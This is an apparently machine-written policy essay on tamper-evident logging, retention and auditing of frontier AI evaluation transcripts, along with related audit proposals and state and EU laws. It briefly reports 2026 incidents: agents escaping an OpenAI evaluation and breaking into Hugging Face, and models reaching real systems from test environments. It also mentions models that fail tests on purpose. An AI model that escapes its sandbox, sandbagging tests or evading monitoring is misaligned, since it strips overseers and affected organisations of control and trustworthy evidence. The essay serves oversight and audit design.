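| Doubts left | Anything done to the runs before the report | Swapped models and unlogged runs | Runs on other machines, weak tests, a model that fails on purpose |

The staff figures are rough estimates for a team that already has a working harness. The enclave figure is the least certain because few teams have built such a system. The computing costs use the same small-model price as before, so a frontier model would cost many times more.

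The transcripts take up 96 GB at about four bytes per token. Keeping one copy for ten years costs about $230 at two cents per gigabyte per month, so storage cost is not a good reason for a developer to delete them after a few months.

A buyer mainly wants to know whether it received the product that was tested, so it will usually need only the basic package and a contract that requires the seller to keep the transcripts. A regulator should ask for the log package when a test decides whether a developer may release a model, because the developer then has a strong reason to remove bad runs. The enclave package makes most sense when the developer won't share its weights and the evaluator won't share its questions.

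Google and an outside evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), have tried this last arrangement. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes their test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which used unpublished prompts from a standard safety suite. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted prompts and weights entered Google's enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The pilot shows that the method works on a commercial model, but a set of prompts is much easier to run in an enclave than an agent that uses tools and websites for hours.

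### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company. It places tamper-evident logs at the highest level.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Records the auditor uses | What it can miss |
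|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Mostly the company's own statements, plus tests through an API | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, and records of computing use | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs whose origin cryptography can confirm | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
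| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all the company's infrastructure | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon.

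Tamper-evident logging of one campaign need not wait for AAL-4, which covers a whole company and includes formally verified software and hardware inspections. The log needs only a separate machine, ordinary open-source software and a few witnesses. At $1,000 per staff day, the log package would cost about $43,000 for the first campaign, or 7 to 14 percent of the estimated price of an AAL-1 audit. Later campaigns would cost about $3,000 each.

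The log would be particularly useful at AAL-2. Auditors at this level rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose cherry-picked results. Reruns will expose large distortions but can miss small ones. In the earlier example, a developer reported 47.7 percent, the lowest of five results, for a model with a true rate of 50 percent. If an auditor reruns 300 tasks, chance can shift the result by nearly six points in either direction, so the auditor can't tell the two rates apart.

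A log that witnesses have followed since the first run lets the auditor draw its sample from a list that the developer can no longer edit, though it doesn't solve the problem if the developer hid the other four campaigns. Without such a log, AAL-2 auditors have to assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving them about the logs it hands over.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The same rule should apply to missing transcripts.

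### A scale for the records themselves

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) rates the protection of an agent's records from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. Level 1 records are append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them. Level 2 records have hash chains, and level 3 records have digital signatures. Only two of the approaches the paper surveys offered any cryptographic protection or evidence of tampering. The paper covers research and published frameworks but no commercial systems, which may have protections that outsiders can't see.

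The scale is a convenient way to describe a log, but its top level is too low for a developer that tests its own model. According to Nian and colleagues, signatures let a third party verify the record without relying on the original system. Signatures protect against an outside intruder, but a developer that holds the signing key can still rewrite a level 3 log. An auditor who uses the scale should also ask who holds the key and which outsiders hold the log heads.

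Nian and colleagues offer some evidence that logging adds little delay. They cite Aegis, a program they built that checks each tool call against a policy before letting it through and adds a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, and hashing probably accounted for less than half of that. At that rate, a run with 200 tool calls would take less than two seconds longer. The researchers acknowledge that independent tests would make their case stronger.

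The paper's most useful point for a buyer is that if a rule depends on a fact the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, a signed record without the network settings can't show whether a test was isolated from the internet. Nian and colleagues propose a short disclosure card with six questions, including what protects the records from modification and what happens when logs are missing. A buyer could put these questions in a contract almost unchanged.

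### Identity hashes and escrow

On 28 August 2026, Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, published a plan that would go further in public. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposes three steps:

1. Every deployed version of a model carries a hash in its public name, and runs on software that gives the same output each time.
2. A secure enclave records the tests behind the model's system card (the safety report published at release), with complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
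3. The developer puts an identical copy of the model in escrow, on a schedule fixed in advance for its release.

A hash in the model's name would help outside evaluators who have only API access, because they could see when the provider claims to have changed the model. They would still need a replay or an enclave to check the claim, and the repeatable software needed for a replay runs more slowly.

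Unlike the other two steps, escrow would let outsiders eventually rerun the tests even if the developer had deleted the weights or refused to let anyone load them. A hash of the weights is of little use in those cases. But whoever holds the copy becomes a target for thieves, and the release date is hard to set. Tang suggests, as an example, releasing a model once public models have overtaken it on every risk that the developer tracks, but the developer and its critics could disagree about when that has happened. For a model with dangerous abilities, it would be safer to let approved auditors use the escrowed copy on a secure site and never publish it.

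Like any enclave record, the plan's "complete transcripts" would leave out tests on other machines.

### The case for spending the money elsewhere

A sceptic could still prefer an ordinary archive. A company can store its transcripts in a system that blocks changes and deletions for a set period, and keep a backup elsewhere. This costs little and protects against accidents, which are more common than fraud. Hashes alone don't preserve records, so a developer that published every log head but lost its transcripts would have proved only that it once had some records.

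An outside custodian adds further protection. If an audit firm receives an encrypted copy of every transcript each evening, the developer can't change or delete that copy. The firm can detect differences by comparing it with the developer's version, without a Merkle tree. This is a strong argument, and a trusted custodian may be enough for a single campaign.

However, readers then have to trust the custodian instead of the developer. A log head published on the same evening lets them check the custodian's copy too, and it lets the developer defend itself if the custodian makes a mistake. Since the developer has to send the transcripts anyway, hashing them adds little work. Anyone who can do only one of these should choose the custodian's copy over the published log head.

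Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, can learn things that no log contains. They can ask why a team reserved a cluster for a weekend, or hear about an abandoned campaign. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Accenture's evaluators will have access similar to that of employees. But another part of Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of its AI tools, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

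METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, has disclosed a milder version of the problem. It takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for free computing and access to unreleased models. An embedded evaluator can give readers a check that doesn't depend on the evaluator's goodwill by sending each evening's log head to outside witnesses, which takes a few minutes a day.

The most serious objection to these methods is that proofs can make a poor test look rigorous. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, got four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra before its release, according to NPR. OpenAI had agreed to five, and AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even a perfect log of the work would not have given SecureBio enough time. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford,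 told NPR that the results become less reliable as systems become more complex.

A well-documented test can also cover the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known system and misses a riskier one. A developer could publish a faultless record for its flagship chatbot while its staff use an untested internal model with far wider permissions.

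Developers and evaluators can reduce the danger by stating the evaluation's limits next to the proof. The report should say how many days the evaluator had, what access it asked for and didn't get, and which models it didn't test. The label "verified record" is accurate, but "verified evaluation" suggests that somebody has checked the quality of the test. If setting up the log would take time away from a test that is already too short, the evaluator should use the basic package and spend the time on testing.

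### How the 2026 incidents test these arguments

This summer, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity evaluation runs. According to a commentary in SC Media, it found three cases in which models had reached real computer systems from the test environments of outside companies. Of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact, two hadn't noticed anything. Without the old transcripts, those two might never have found out.

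In this case, what mattered was that Anthropic kept all the logs. If it had saved a random 3,000 of the 141,000 runs, the sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the three cases. Hashes would not have helped Anthropic find them. They could help an outsider check that there were only three, since Anthropic could have left an embarrassing run out of the review, but the outsider would also need a log of the hashes that witnesses had followed since the runs took place, and a way to search the transcripts.

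In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which could not recover some of the agents' logs. A hash chain on the same machines would not have brought them back, but an outside copy of each entry would have, if the intruders couldn't reach it. If an outsider had held only the log heads, investigators could have worked out how many entries were missing but not what they contained.

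On the other side, the OpenAI evaluation from which the agents had escaped left detailed traces, which SC Media credits with letting an independent review reconstruct much of what happened. Again, the main achievement was keeping them. But a company under investigation has a reason to hand over an incomplete set, so proof would have added more here than in the other two examples. The reviewers would have been in a stronger position if witnesses had held the log heads from before the incident.

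The third example is a supplier's mistake. OpenAI disclosed that a test environment run by the security firm Irregular was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. A made-up target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. Irregular later traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in one test scenario. Its other customers would want to know whether their tests had used the faulty setup.

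SC Media's commentary therefore asks buyers to demand a dated record of every run. It should contain:

- the version of the harness or test environment
- the network access that was actually in force
- the permitted targets
- the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- the test dates and an identifier for the stored evidence

The contract should also require the evaluator to tell customers about any serious fault in a setup they used, even if someone else's test revealed it. Customers should be able to ask which of their past runs the fault affected.

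Most of this is ordinary record keeping, and the basic package covers it if the manifest has the right fields. The network setting needs particular care because a hash of the firewall rules records only what the evaluator intended, and in Irregular's case the intention was fine. The harness should therefore also try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox at the start of each run and log the result.

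Proof becomes useful when the evaluator tells a customer that its runs were not affected. The evaluator would benefit from saying so and could edit an old record to support the claim. A customer that received the timestamped manifest on the day of the test can check whether the record has changed since. An ordinary email with the manifest attached would work nearly as well between the two companies. The timestamp is better evidence for a third party, such as an insurer or a court, that trusts neither company.

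### What the law makes developers keep

The EU has the longest retention period. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document their evaluations and adversarial tests. Its voluntary code of practice asks signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It also asks them to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations". This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring integrity, but it does not cover a company that deliberately rewrites its own log. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them.

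California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a developer in New York may remove trade secrets and security details from a report, but must describe and justify the removal and keep the full information for five years. The law firm says the two states' requirements for these frameworks and reports are identical.

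The five-year rule is much narrower than it seems. On a plain reading, it covers only information that the developer cut from a published document. If a report only ever gave a success rate, the 12,000 transcripts were never cut from it, so the rule wouldn't require the developer to keep them.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. As signed in December 2025, it required developers to record and retain information about their tests, according to the National Law Review, and PYMNTS reported that the records were meant to let third parties repeat the safety assessments. Developers also had to keep their full safety protocols while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The final version follows California's law more closely and appears to have dropped the duty to make tests repeatable. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations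 (RAISE Act)* notes that an earlier amendment had already removed compulsory outside audits.

Illinois kept the audits in its bill, SB 315. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* describes the bill, which lawmakers have since passed, as closely modelled on the other two laws, with third-party audits to check that companies follow their own safety frameworks. Its retention rules are probably similar to theirs. An auditor could ask to see test records, but a company whose framework doesn't promise a tamper-evident log can pass the audit without one.

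Under the Great American AI Act, a federal draft bill, licensed auditors would also judge whether a company's measures are adequate, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. They could criticise a developer for weak records even if it had kept every promise. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, and Transformer doubted that it would pass. For now, companies have only made a voluntary pledge, at the White House on 29 September, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

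None of these requirements obliges a developer to prove that its test records are unaltered, which is odd given how heavily the laws rely on what companies report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, explains that the law relies on developers to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Those claims are hard to verify if a developer can alter the evidence before anyone asks for it.

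New York may be able to close the gap without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new state office write rules. MultiState adds that the state may consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. The office could require developers to keep every transcript from their dangerous-capability tests for at least five years and to file a log head each evening during a test campaign. These filings would make the state one of the witnesses without revealing the results to it. The rule would require little of developers beyond the log package, though lawyers may dispute whether the office has the power to impose it.
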